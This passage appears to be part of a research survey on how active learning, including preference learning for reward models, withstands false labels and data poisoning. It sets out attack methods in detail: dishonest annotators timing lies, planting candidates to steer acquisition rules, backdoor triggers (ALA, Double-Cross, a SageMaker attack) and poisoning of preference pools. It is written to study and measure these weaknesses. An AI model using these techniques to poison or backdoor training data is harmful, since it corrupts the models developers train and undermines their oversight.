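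Suppose the developer instead asks about 20 evenly spaced pairs, at 0.025, 0.075 and so on, and picks the threshold that contradicts the fewest labels. A lie at 0.475 or 0.525 leaves the best fit between 0.275 and 0.325, because a threshold near 0.5 would contradict at least three honest labels. Even a well-placed lie, such as one at 0.375, can only make a threshold near 0.40 fit as well as one near 0.30. But when there are no lies, this method locates the threshold only to within 0.05, while 20 binary-search questions locate it to within a millionth.

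After a false answer about any point, the later honest answers all move the binary search towards that point, so it ends there. The error is therefore the distance between that point and the true threshold.

| Question | Point | Final error if this answer is the only lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.0125 |
| 5 | 0.28125 | 0.01875 |

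The learner assigns equal probability to both answers for all five questions. A corrupted label does the most harm on the pair whose true preference is furthest from a tie, and very little on pairs that are nearly tied. This is the opposite of the usual claim that corrupted labels do more harm on close comparisons.

Corrupting a later question can cause a larger error than corrupting the first. If the true threshold were 0.49, a lie at 0.5 would put the final estimate off by only 0.01, while a lie at 0.25 would put it off by 0.24. A strong adversary who knows the threshold can wait for the most harmful question to corrupt, but a dishonest annotator who receives a random 5% of the questions has only a 23% chance of getting at least one of the first five.

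### Searching with a limited number of lies

The mathematician Stanisław Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find a number between 1 and a million if one answer may be a lie. Twenty are enough if every answer is true. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof of Andrzej Pelc's result that one possible lie raises the number to 25.

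A counting argument shows why 24 questions are too few. With $q$ questions, each number can produce $q+1$ sequences of answers, one with no lie and one for each place the lie could fall. The sequences for different numbers must differ, and only $2^q$ sequences exist, so $n$ numbers require $n(q+1)\le 2^q$. For a million numbers and 24 questions, the left side is 25 million and the right side is about 17 million.

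Osthus and Watkinson's strategy starts with 20 questions about the number's binary digits. One number then fits every answer, and 20 others fit all but one. Five more questions are enough to find the right number among these 21.

Rivest, Meyer and colleagues, in *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*, solved the threshold version for any number of lies. Their learner discards a candidate only after more than $E$ answers have contradicted it, where $E$ is the largest number of lies allowed. Until then the candidate carries a weight, equal to the number of ways the remaining lies could still fall if it were the true threshold. Each question splits the total weight in half. After $Q$ questions, the candidates that remain cover at most

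$$2^{-Q}\sum_{i=0}^{E}\binom{Q}{i}$$

of the original range, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller region. The table applies this formula to a search that has to narrow the range to 0.001. The last column is for a cruder method that asks each question of an ordinary search $2E+1$ times and takes the majority answer.

| Lies allowed | Questions needed | With repeated questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
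| 1 | 14 | 30 |
| 2 | 18 | 50 |
| 3 | 21 | 70 |
| 5 | 27 | 110 |

The remaining region may be in several pieces, and up to $E$ further questions reduce it to one piece. Finding one of $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n+E\log_2\log_2 n$ questions in total, ignoring smaller terms. Each of the $E$ possible lies therefore adds only a few questions, even when $n$ is very large.

The learner can also look for signs of a lie and backtrack. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) points out that a false answer is followed by a run of identical honest ones, like the string of "shorter" answers after the lie at 0.5. If every threshold was equally likely at the start, the probability of ten such answers in a row without a lie is about 1 in 1,000. The paper's method checks for these runs, repeats the suspicious question until a majority settles the answer, and restarts from there.

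Dagan and colleagues also report limits for a liar who can falsify a fixed share of all the answers. A questioner who adapts to the answers can succeed if that share is below one third, while one who fixes every question in advance can tolerate at most one quarter. Adaptive questioning can therefore withstand more lies than fixed questioning if its designer plans for them. The one-third limit rises to one half if the liar must also stay within the allowed share at every earlier point. This extra rule only prevents lies from clustering near the start, so early clusters explain the whole difference between one third and one half.

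These methods suit questions with clear answers. Real annotators would split almost evenly on pairs near 0.30, which make up most of the search's later queries, and each honest minority vote would count as one of the lies the method can tolerate.

### Learners that discard and learners that refit

Binary search is a simple case of a learner that keeps a version space, the set of hypotheses it has not yet ruled out. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes a general version called CAL, after its inventors Cohn, Atlas and Ladner. CAL asks for a label only if the remaining hypotheses disagree about it, and otherwise fills in the label they agree on. After the lie at 0.5, every remaining threshold is above 0.5, so CAL would record the wrong winner for a pair at 0.4 without ever asking about it.

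A learner that refits to all its labels can recover. Suppose the pool contains 100 pairs at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00, and the learner always asks about an unlabelled pair closest to its current threshold. After the lie at 0.50, it works its way down to 0.51 as before. It soon runs out of unlabelled pairs just above the threshold and asks about 0.49 and 0.48, where honest annotators choose the shorter response. A threshold near 0.50 then contradicts two labels while a lower one contradicts only the lie, so the learner moves down and eventually finds 0.30.

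Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) make the same case against version spaces in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, noting that a single mishap could permanently exclude the best hypothesis. They were thinking of modelling failures and approximations, but a malicious label has the same effect. Their learner refits over all hypotheses and gives every comparison some chance of being queried.

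A version space can also tolerate some contradictions. Dasgupta describes a successor to CAL that keeps every hypothesis whose error rate is within a margin of the best one. With a margin of about $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ labels, the true threshold could contradict about ten more of the first 100 labels than the best-fitting threshold and stay in the version space. Robust CAL uses a similar margin, and Chen, Du and Jamieson designed CALruption to handle corruption that defeats Robust CAL.

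This tolerance requires more answers when there are many features. Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents*, study a seller who sets prices for apartments with different features and sees only whether each customer books. Their learner keeps every candidate that at most $\bar c$ answers contradict. With $d$ features, it may need on the order of $d^2\bar c$ answers before it can safely discard any candidate, or about 400 for 20 features and one lie, ignoring constant factors.

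They also offer a learner based on gradient descent that never discards anything. Over $T$ rounds with $C$ false answers, its total pricing error grows in proportion to $\sqrt T+C$, so each false answer adds a limited amount. When every answer is honest, it learns more slowly than a binary-search method, whose total error grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

*Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023) adds a safeguard that uses fewer queries, in which the learner queries both ends of the current range before relying on it. In the example, asking about 0.5 again would produce an honest answer that contradicts the lie.

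### Regions the learner never asks about

Refitting only helps if the learner collects labels that contradict its mistake. Dasgupta gives an example in which the learner never collects them, although every label is honest. The pool lies along a line in four groups containing 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the points. A small initial sample may come entirely from the two large groups. The first boundary then falls in the third group, and all later queries are for points near it. The learner therefore never corrects its wrong label for the whole second group. Its final error rate is 5%, compared with 2.5% for the best threshold.

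CAL's successor avoids this mistake because it keeps every threshold between the two large groups, so it still queries the second group. A strict version space covers regions that honest sampling missed, but it cannot recover from a malicious label. A learner that refits can recover, though it may never make the queries that would expose the bad label.

With 20 random starting labels, there is a 36% chance that none comes from the second group and a 38% chance that exactly one does. An attacker who flips that one label when it appears raises the chance of starting without any honest evidence about the group from 36% to 74%.

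*DEUCE* (2025) traces this "missed cluster effect" to 2006 work on text classification. *D-CALM* (2023) describes the same loop, in which a classifier that never queries the samples it is confident about can become confidently wrong. To counter this, *D-CALM* groups the data into clusters and queries some samples from each.

A few false labels on early medical questions could teach a reward model that answers without safety warnings are much better. The model would then predict large reward gaps on similar pairs, so a rule that selects pairs with the smallest gap would choose pairs on other topics. Selection by expected information gain could also skip these pairs if every model in the ensemble had learned the same error.

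APL seeks wide gaps, so it would instead query those medical pairs, where an honest label would produce a large correction. With a fixed pool and frozen features, a false label can't steer an unweighted D-optimal design away from any region, because that design doesn't use the labels.

### How long a bad start lasts

Phillips, Chang and Friedler (2017), in *Interpretable Active Learning*, measured how long the effects of a starting sample last. They used records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would be arrested again within two years. A logistic regression started from each of 150 random samples of 400 people and made 1,500 further queries, always choosing the person it was least certain about. Phillips and colleagues compared how often the model was confident in its predictions for people of one race and for everyone else.

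Samples that began with a larger confidence gap tended to end with a larger one. The starting gap explained about 26% of the variation in the final gap for Black people, 24% for white people and 12% for Hispanic people. Phillips and colleagues call the effects strong and long-lasting, but most of the variation within each group had other causes. The starting sample also made up 21% of the final training data, so some of the gap should persist under any selection rule. They report no comparison with random selection, and they did not corrupt any labels.

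Results on larger datasets are more reassuring for some models. *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (Prabhu, Dognin and Singh, 2019) reports 2,304 text-classification experiments on datasets of 120,000 to 3.6 million texts. The experiments tested whether learners with different random starting sets then queried the same texts.

| Dataset and model | Overlap, different starts | Overlap, same start | Overlap by chance |
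|---|---|---|---|
| Sogou News, FastText | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.8% |
| Yelp (positive or negative), FastText | 42.9% | 43.7% | 0.9% |
| Sogou News, naive Bayes | 55.5% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Yelp (positive or negative), naive Bayes | 16.0% | 100% | 0.9% |

Changing the starting set made little more difference to FastText, a small neural text classifier, than retraining it from the same set, but the starting set sometimes determined most of the later queries for naive Bayes, a simpler model based on word counts. These starting sets were random and correctly labelled, so the result doesn't show that FastText would recover from an attack.

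*Semi-supervised Active Regression* (Devvrit, Rajaraman and Awasthi, 2021) illustrates a harsher case with a diagram. The learner starts with labelled points from unrepresentative parts of the data, which put its boundary in the wrong place. It then queries points close to that boundary. Points on both sides have the same label, so they don't show which way the boundary should move.

Devvrit and colleagues say that uncertainty sampling fails to converge to the best classifier in this case, though elsewhere they say only that it may converge very slowly. Slow convergence is more plausible for a learner that refits, since labels on the wrong side of the boundary still count against that boundary. The delay depends on how many new labels it takes to outweigh the old ones. Their own method, which is for linear regression, samples points using only the points' features, so false labels couldn't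 affect which points are sampled.

In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) used biased labels throughout training, not only at the start. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to detect offensive language in tweets. For each tweet, they used the label from whichever of about ten annotators was most biased against African American English. The classifier started with 10 labels and received 10 more per round for 60 rounds.

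The difference in accuracy between tweets in African American English and other tweets shrank towards zero when measured with the biased labels, but grew when measured with more careful labels. A developer who tests a model on labels from the annotators who produced the biased ones could therefore see an improvement while the model gets worse.

Uncertainty sampling looked like the fairest of the five selection methods when measured on the biased labels, but it was the least fair when measured on the careful ones. Random selection was fairer on the careful labels, which suggests that active selection made the bias worse. But random selection showed a similar pattern as labels accumulated, so biased labels cause much of this problem even without active selection.

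### When the model also writes the candidates

In a loop like the one Muldrew and colleagues describe, the updated model generates the next candidates. If early false labels favour long answers, both responses in each new pair will be long, and annotators who prefer short answers will have few chances to say so.

This slows recovery because later labels carry less Fisher information about length. If the responses in a pair differ by one unit of length in the first round but by only 0.2 in a later round, and are otherwise equal, the later label carries $0.2^2=0.04$ times as much information as the first-round label. It then takes 25 honest labels to provide as much information as one would have at the start. A learner with a fixed pool could still go back and ask about a short response.

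Some common design choices limit the effect. Muldrew and colleagues retrain on all the labels in each round, so later labels can still outweigh early ones. DPO's pull towards the reference model also preserves some variety in what the model writes. Melikidze and colleagues avoid the problem by taking responses from 30 other models.

None of these studies isolates the effect of model-written candidates. Phillips et al., Prabhu et al. and Li et al. all selected from fixed pools. Muldrew et al. had the model write its own candidates but did not deliberately corrupt GPT-4's labels. Researchers could isolate the effect by flipping the same early labels in two runs that use the same acquisition rule. The updated model would write the candidates in one run, and a frozen copy of the starting model would write them in the other. Repeating both runs with random selection would show how much of the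 harm comes from selecting the candidates and how much comes from writing them.

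## Can an attacker plant candidates to steer which questions are asked?

Anyone who can add prompts or responses to the candidate pool can influence which questions an active learner asks, without changing any labels. If items are selected at random, an attacker who supplies 0.5% of the pool can expect about 0.5% of the labels to go to their items. An acquisition rule favours items with particular properties, so an attacker who can produce such items may receive a much larger share of the labels.

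An attacker can often tamper with the candidate pool more easily than with the labels. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, notes that developers review unlabelled data less than labelled data. Carlini planted examples that made up 0.1% of the dataset and manipulated models that train directly on unlabelled examples. An active learner usually trains only on the items it selects, so a planted item can do harm only if the learner selects it.

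### Salting the pool near the boundary

*Adversarial Active Learning* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2014) demonstrated an early attack on a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. The learner always asked for the label of the point nearest its current boundary. In each round, the attacker "salted" the pool with one new point near the boundary, placed where its label would reduce accuracy most.

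Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), a separate group, objected in *Adversarial Learning* that this attack appeared to rely on annotators mislabelling the planted points. The attacker also knew the exact classifier after every round and the true distribution of the data, which even an insider wouldn't know.

Miller, Hu and colleagues then tested planting points that would be labelled correctly. Their attacker knew the current classifier and its data but not the true distribution. In the same two-dimensional problem, the planted points tilted the boundary and reduced accuracy for about the first 15 queries, and then the learner recovered. Once the boundary was nearly right, correctly labelled points beside it may have helped to refine it.

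The delay was much longer when the learner had to distinguish handwritten 5s from 6s using 784 pixels. Choosing the image nearest the boundary was the best strategy without the attack and the worst with it, because the learner picked the planted image every time. Some planted images looked like a 5 and a 6 superimposed. A simulated annotator labelled them, but a person might have refused.

With correct labels, then, salting mainly wasted queries. That can still do lasting harm if the labelling budget runs out before the learner recovers.

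### How much selection adds to an attack

Backdoor attacks can do lasting harm even when every label is correct. The attacker adds a faint pattern, called a trigger, to training images from one class, such as ships. Annotators label the images correctly, but the model may learn to associate the trigger with ships. If it does, the attacker can add the trigger to a picture of a dog and have the model classify it as a ship.

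*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ALA, a backdoor attack on active learners. The attacker can inspect the current model's architecture and parameters and alter some new images before they enter the pool, but can't change labels or the original training data. ALA starts with images the model is already unsure about, adds the trigger, and searches for small variations that make the model more uncertain.

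Zhi and colleagues tested ALA on three image datasets with ten classes each: Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers). On each, a trained model had to adapt to a pool of distorted images that it misclassified. The attacker planted 0.5% or 1% of the pool, and the learner requested labels for 10% of the pool over ten rounds.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with 0.5% planted images and a faint wave pattern, called SIG, as the trigger. "Least confidence" selects the images whose most likely class has the lowest predicted probability. Attack success is how often the model assigned test images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

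| Acquisition rule | Planted images selected, before and after optimization | Attack success, before and after optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% to 8.6% | 14.6% to 16.4% |
| Smallest margin | 14.6% to 35.5% | 21.0% to 30.0% |
| Highest entropy | 29.1% to 89.4% | 29.7% to 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% to 95.8% | 27.1% to 48.2% |

These figures average over attacks on each of the ten classes, so the attack would succeed about 10% of the time on a model that ignored the trigger. The success rate stayed close to that level under random selection and came near its maximum under entropy selection. When Zhi and colleagues forced the learner to select every planted image in the first round, the attack succeeded 46.0% of the time.

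The attack had its largest effect in the first round. The attacker planted 50 images in a pool of about 10,000 (0.5%), and the entropy rule selected about 45 of them in the first round of 100 queries. The learner selected hardly any of the remaining planted images later, probably because the first round of training moved its decision boundaries.

ALA worked less well against the smallest-margin rule because it optimized the images for entropy. With ten classes, a model's predictions can have high entropy even when the probabilities of its top two classes aren't especially close. Preference comparisons would lack this protection because all three uncertainty rules pick the same near-ties.

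The next table shows attack success on all three datasets after optimization, again with the SIG trigger. The last column shows the result when the learner is forced to select every planted image in the first round.

| Dataset and planted share | Random | Margin | Entropy | Least confidence | Forced selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.5% | 18.1% | 21.7% | 29.0% | 33.6% | 33.3% |
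| Fashion-MNIST, 1% | 21.6% | 27.0% | 34.2% | 34.8% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 16.4% | 30.0% | 43.7% | 48.2% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 19.9% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 52.2% | 60.3% |
| SVHN, 0.5% | 64.6% | 77.3% | 93.0% | 87.8% | 91.6% |
| SVHN, 1% | 84.4% | 90.6% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 94.3% |

The highest success rate, 94%, is weak evidence that active selection helps an attacker, since the same attack succeeded 84% of the time under random selection. Active selection can amplify an attack only if the model also learns the trigger from the selected images. With a different trigger, called CL, and 1% planted images on SVHN, the entropy rule selected 67% of the planted images, but attack success stayed at 10%.

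Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss the attack. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5% planted images and entropy selection, the attacked model classified 55.2% of the clean images in the pool correctly, compared with 55.0% for a model trained without planted images.

### What the attacker has to know

ALA's advantage disappeared when the attacker couldn't inspect the target model. Zhi and colleagues optimized images on one model and planted them in the pool of another with a different architecture or a different random initialization. The planted images were then selected, and the attack succeeded, about as often as under random selection. Standard techniques for transferring attacks between models didn't help. Images that made one model highly uncertain often didn't have that effect on another.

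This may be less of an obstacle with some text classifiers. Prabhu and colleagues found that FastText models trained from different starting sets still queried many of the same texts, although they didn't test planted texts.

*Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) studied an outside attacker who could submit images to a model and see its predictions but not its parameters. In the easier setting, the attacker knew the acquisition rule and saw the model's confidence in each class. In the harder setting, the attacker saw only the predicted class and treated wrong predictions as a sign of uncertainty.

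Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues used up to about 520,000 queries to train a network that generates triggers. On ImageNet, a dataset of 1.3 million photographs, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time when triggered images made up less than 0.1% of the training data. In the harder setting, it succeeded 68% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 48% on SVHN, averaged over target classes.

They also tested the attack on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial service with an active-learning option for labelling, using their own model as the target. By default, the service sent an image to human annotators if the model's top two class probabilities were less than 0.5 apart. All the triggered images met this condition, and 98.1% received the labels the attacker wanted, while 99.1% of clean images were labelled correctly. A fixed threshold makes planting easier than in ALA's setting, because planted images don't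 have to outrank others for a limited number of places.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) described an attack that needed even less access. The learner used a frozen public network to extract features and trained a small classifier on top. The attacker, who knew which network it was but not the classifier or the acquisition rule, altered images of different classes so that the network gave them all nearly the same features.

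Annotators could still recognise the birds, horses and dogs and label them correctly. But the classifier received nearly identical inputs with conflicting labels, so it stayed uncertain and kept requesting labels for more such images. On STL-10, a dataset of small photographs, the classifier started with 20 clean labels and used all 500 of its queries on planted images. Its accuracy was 34.7%, compared with 86.2% without the attack. Wasted labels may account for much of this loss, since the classifier had only 20 clean examples to learn from.

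A classifier with two layers instead of one selected 86% of the planted images and reached 70.0% accuracy, compared with 84.4% without the attack. Retraining the public network together with the classifier removed the effect entirely, but this takes many more labels than an active learner has at the start.

### Planting before selection and tampering afterwards

Planting candidates may bring no advantage if the attacker makes no effort to match them to the acquisition rule. *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared attackers who put triggered images into the pool with attackers who added triggers after the learner had selected its images. Mendez trained a small neural network on MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (traffic signs) and CIFAR-10, with 15 rounds of 1,500 queries.

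Tampering after selection produced higher and steadier attack success than planting images beforehand. On MNIST, with a trigger that slightly warps the image, the success rate reached nearly 100% with tampering after selection but fluctuated between about 60% and 100% with planting. Mendez attributes the difference to the uncertainty rule, which may not select the planted images.

The poisoning rates in this comparison are percentages of different totals. At a 1% rate, the attacker who planted images beforehand altered 474 of the 47,400 in the MNIST pool, while the one who tampered afterwards altered 15 of the 1,500 selected in each round, or 225 over the 15 rounds. The learner queried 47% of the pool in total, so it would also have selected about 225 planted images if the triggers had not affected its choices. The attacker who planted beforehand altered about twice as many images and still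 did worse.

One possible reason is that once a model has learned a trigger, it will classify other triggered images confidently, so an uncertainty rule will tend to skip them. Zhi and colleagues avoided much of this problem by getting most of their planted images selected in the first round.

In another experiment, Mendez gave some of the selected images both triggers and false labels. The attack worked best on the images the model was most confident about and worst on those it was least confident about. A false label on a confident prediction produces a larger gradient, which may explain the result. The model's uncertainty about a planted image helps an attacker get it selected, but doesn't necessarily make a false label on it more harmful.

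### Which pairs a preference learner would select

No published experiment appears to have shown an attacker steering an active preference learner by planting candidates. The attacks above targeted classifiers of images, sounds or simple points, so their selection and success rates may not hold for preference data.

Research on preference poisoning has mostly studied attacks related to planting candidates. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reviews work on injecting comparisons, flipping labels and manipulating feedback during online learning. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who is limited to an existing dataset and cannot create new pairs. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses attackers who add comparisons to a dataset or synthesize them, but not attackers whose comparisons must first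 be selected by an acquisition rule.

*High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) studies a closer parallel, in which malicious fine-tuning examples must pass a quality filter before they can affect a language model. According to the paper, earlier attacks generally assumed that poisoned examples would go straight into the training data. However, a quality filter selects for different properties than an acquisition rule does, and may reject the unusual examples that an active learner would choose.

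Outsiders have opportunities to plant candidates in a preference pool because prompts can come from users, public datasets or contractors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) warns that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data. In Muldrew and colleagues' loop, the developer's model writes both responses, so an outsider could influence them only through the prompt.

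In Melikidze and colleagues' design, 30 outside models answer every prompt, so an attacker who tampered with one of them would control one response to every prompt. That response would appear in 29 of the 435 possible pairs, so random pairing would select it for about 7% of prompts. A selection rule that favoured it could select it for almost every prompt.

The kind of pair worth planting depends on what the acquisition rule rewards.

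| What the rule favours | Planted pair likely to rank highly | Effect of an honest label | Effect of a false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ties | Responses the model scores equally | Little, if they are near-paraphrases | Large only if the responses differ substantially |
| High leverage | Responses that differ in a way earlier labels haven't covered | Often informative | Large error about an unfamiliar feature |
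| Disagreement within an ensemble | A pair on which models confidently predict different winners | Helps settle the disagreement | Supports the models that are wrong |
| Contests between top responses | Two responses that could each be the best | Helps identify the better one | May promote the worse one |
| Wide predicted gaps | One response the model scores far above the other | Little, if the model is right | Large, but a second annotator would probably disagree |

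An attacker who knows the feature network and the rest of the pool could predict which pairs an unweighted D-optimal design will choose, even without knowing the learned rewards. Planting pairs in the pool can steer these choices, though false labels can't if the pool is fixed.

Müller and Böttinger's attack would probably work better against a smallest-margin rule than a leverage-based one. Suppose many planted pairs have the same feature difference, but honest annotators prefer the first response in half of them and the second in the other half. The model would keep predicting 50:50, so the smallest-margin rule would keep selecting these pairs. A D-optimal rule would switch to other pairs, because each label lowers the planted pairs' leverage.

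### Adding a dishonest annotator

If the annotators are honest, a planted pair may waste a label or teach the model a misleading association, but the attacker can't choose the answer. A dishonest annotator who can't plant pairs can choose answers only for the questions that happen to arrive. An attacker who can do both can create the dangerous case described earlier, in which the model is uncertain about a pair, honest people would agree on the answer, and only one person is asked.

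Suppose an attacker plants 50 comparisons in a pool of 10,000, the learner asks for 1,000 labels, and a dishonest annotator answers a random 5% of the questions. Random selection would pick about five of the planted pairs, giving the annotator a 22% chance of receiving at least one. If active selection picked 45, as ALA's did on CIFAR-10, the chance would be 90%.

Planting near-copies may not increase the average damage. If the 50 pairs are near-ties that test the same one-unit feature, and no other pairs test it, the other annotators' honest answers dilute the false ones. With five labels on the feature, each flip moves the estimate by about 0.8, and the malicious annotator makes 0.25 flips on average. With 45 labels, each flip moves it by about 0.09, and the annotator makes 2.25 on average. The expected shift is 0.2 in both cases, but the damage is more predictable with 45 labels.

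The attacker gains more by planting pairs that each test a different feature, because no honest label on another pair can then offset a false one. The annotator would control what the model learned about 2.25 features on average, compared with 0.25 under random selection.

Planting can also help the annotator avoid detection. The annotator could recognise the two or so planted questions among the roughly 50 they receive, lie about those and answer the rest honestly. Methods that estimate one reliability score per annotator would then give this annotator a nearly normal score.

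An intruder on the labelling platform who could change the answers to all the planted pairs would control about 45 of the 1,000 labels under active selection, compared with five under random selection. On some platforms, an ordinary user would have similar control. For example, the visitor who writes a prompt on Chatbot Arena also votes on the responses. If an active learner selected its training comparisons from such a site, an attacker could supply both the planted prompt and the false label.

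## How large is the amplification when it is measured?

To measure amplification, researchers need four training runs: active and random selection, each with clean and poisoned labels. If an active learner makes more mistakes after an attack, active selection isn't necessarily the cause, because the same flips might have done as much harm to a learner that picked its comparisons at random.

### Calculating the ratio

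The damage under a selection rule is the error rate with poisoned labels minus the error rate with clean ones. The amplification ratio compares the damage under the two rules:

$$A=\frac{E_{\text{active, poisoned}}-E_{\text{active, clean}}}{E_{\text{random, poisoned}}-E_{\text{random, clean}}}$$

In an invented example, an attack raises the error rate from 10% to 16% under active selection and from 12% to 14% under random selection. The damage is 6 percentage points with active selection and 2 with random selection, a ratio of 3, but the final error rates differ by only 2 points.

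The ratio doesn't show which learner ends up more accurate. If the active learner had started at 6% and risen to 12%, the ratio would still be 3, but the active learner would end up 2 points more accurate. Active selection remains the better choice as long as the extra damage is smaller than its advantage on clean labels.

The ratio is also unreliable when the attack does little damage under random selection. If that damage is 2 points, give or take 1, a ratio of 3 could be anywhere from 2 to 6. A high baseline has the opposite effect, as with the ALA image attack on SVHN, which already worked well under random selection.

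*Noisy Batch Active Learning with Deterministic Annealing* (Gupta, Sahu and Lin, 2019) shows that earlier active methods lose accuracy on handwritten digits when some labels are randomly wrong. This loss under active selection is only the numerator of the amplification ratio.

### What to hold equal

The ratio also depends on how researchers match the runs. Suppose every 1% of false labels in the training data adds one point of error under both active and random selection. Suppose also that, without false labels, active selection needs 500 labels to reach the accuracy that random selection reaches with 1,000.

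| Held equal | False labels, active | False labels, random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labels and number of flips | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 1 |
| Clean accuracy and number of flips | 20 of 500 | 20 of 1,000 | 2 |
| Clean accuracy and share of flips | 10 of 500 | 20 of 1,000 | 1 |
| Number of labels and false labels in the pool | 60 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 3 |

In the last row, the attacker falsified labels before selection began, and the active learner happened to pick those comparisons three times as often.

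The right quantity to match in the comparison depends on the attacker and on the developer's plans. A strong adversary with a flip budget can flip a fixed number of labels, a dishonest annotator who answers 5% of the questions controls a fixed share of the labels, and an attacker who tampers with stored labels in advance corrupts a fixed number in the pool. Matching on clean accuracy suits a developer who uses active selection to buy fewer labels, while matching on the number of labels suits one who wants a better model for the same money.

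### More false labels, or more harmful ones?

Active selection could be more vulnerable to false labels because it collects more of them, or because it collects them where each does more harm. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) tested these explanations separately on three public datasets: Breast Cancer Wisconsin (569 cases, 30 features), Banknote Authentication (1,372 cases, 4 features) and MAGIC Gamma Telescope (19,020 cases, 10 features). Each task was to sort single cases into two classes, not to compare responses.

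Both learners used logistic regression. They started with the same 20 correct labels and added five labels at a time until they had 120. The active learner chose the five cases closest to its current decision boundary each time. Uy ran each comparison on 100 random splits of the data and averaged balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, over the run from 20 to 120 labels.

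Uy added two kinds of noise, at average rates of up to 30%. Constant noise flipped every label with the same probability. For difficulty-dependent noise, a separate model, a random forest, gave each case a difficulty $d_i$ between 0 and 1, with 1 for a prediction of exactly 50:50. The flip probability was

$$q_i=\rho+\gamma_\rho\,(d_i-\bar d),$$

where $\rho$ is the average noise rate, $\bar d$ is the average difficulty, and $\gamma_\rho$ is a scaling factor that keeps every $q_i$ below 45%. If the average difficulty were 0.3 and the noise rate 10%, the easiest cases would have a 1% chance of a false label and the hardest a 31% chance. A learner that asked only about the hardest cases would then collect about three times as many false labels as one that asked at random.

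To separate the effects of the number and location of false labels, Uy measured what share of the active learner's labels were false under difficulty-dependent noise, then reran the learner with constant noise set to produce the same share on average. If errors near the boundary were especially harmful, the learner would do worse with difficulty-dependent noise.

The table gives the results in percentage points. "No clear effect" means that no difference survived a correction for the number of tests.

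| Result | Breast Cancer | Banknote | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of active selection with clean labels | 1.77 | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Change in that advantage when noise depended on difficulty instead of being constant | −0.84 to −1.26, at noise rates from 2.5% to 20% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Effect of error location, with shares matched | No clear effect | No clear effect | +1.38 at 10% noise, +1.89 at 15% |

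Errors near the boundary therefore harmed active selection more than evenly spread errors did on one of the three datasets. Once the shares matched, errors near the boundary did no clear extra harm on any dataset, and on MAGIC they did less harm than evenly spread errors. Uy does not identify the reason. One possibility is that cases far from the boundary tend to have longer feature vectors, so false labels on them shift the fit more.

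The average advantage of active selection stayed positive on all three datasets, under both kinds of noise, at every rate up to 30%. The active learner therefore lost at most 1.77 points more to noise than the random learner did on Breast Cancer, and at most 1.09 points more on MAGIC, because a larger difference would have eliminated the advantage. The amplification ratio could still exceed 1. The advantage was less reliable at the end of a run than on average. On Breast Cancer, with 30% difficulty-dependent noise, the active learner finished 0.24 points behind the random learner, although the 95% interval ran from 1.33 points behind to 0.91 ahead.

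The choice of accuracy measure could reverse such comparisons. With 120 clean labels on MAGIC, active selection improved balanced accuracy by 1.12 points. When Uy instead allowed each model to misclassify 10% of background events, active selection reduced the gamma-ray detection rate by 9.23 percentage points.

All of this noise was random rather than adversarial. A fixed formula set the flip probabilities without using the learner's boundary or its queries. The first 20 labels were always correct, and every case was more likely to get a correct label than a false one. An attacker could corrupt the starting labels, falsify every label on one topic, or save false labels for the questions where they would do the most damage. Uy's results show that active selection can tolerate a lot of ordinary error, but they establish no upper limit on the harm from malicious labels.

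### When preferences are noisy or change

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested active selection on comparisons in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They had in mind surveys that ask, for example, which of two patients should receive a kidney. In an earlier kidney survey that they cite, people departed from their usual choice on some repeated comparisons 10% to 18% of the time.

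The experiments used 50 simulated people for each setting, who answered up to 50 comparisons between cases with 3 to 15 features. One active learner chose the pair closest to its current boundary, another chose pairs by expected information gain, and a third learner chose pairs at random. All three fitted a linear model.

| Simulated problem | Active selection compared with random questions |
|---|---|
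| Random error added to the difference in value between two cases | Information gain stayed ahead even with large errors; the boundary rule lost its lead |
| Feature weights vary from one question to the next | Neither active rule had a lead at almost any noise level |
| Preferences change, 5 features | Information gain usually recovered and moved ahead |
| Preferences change after 20 or 30 answers, 10 features | Both active rules were often level or behind |
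| Choices follow a small decision tree, few features | Both active rules were level or behind |
| The learner cannot see some features the person uses | The lead shrank as more features were missing |

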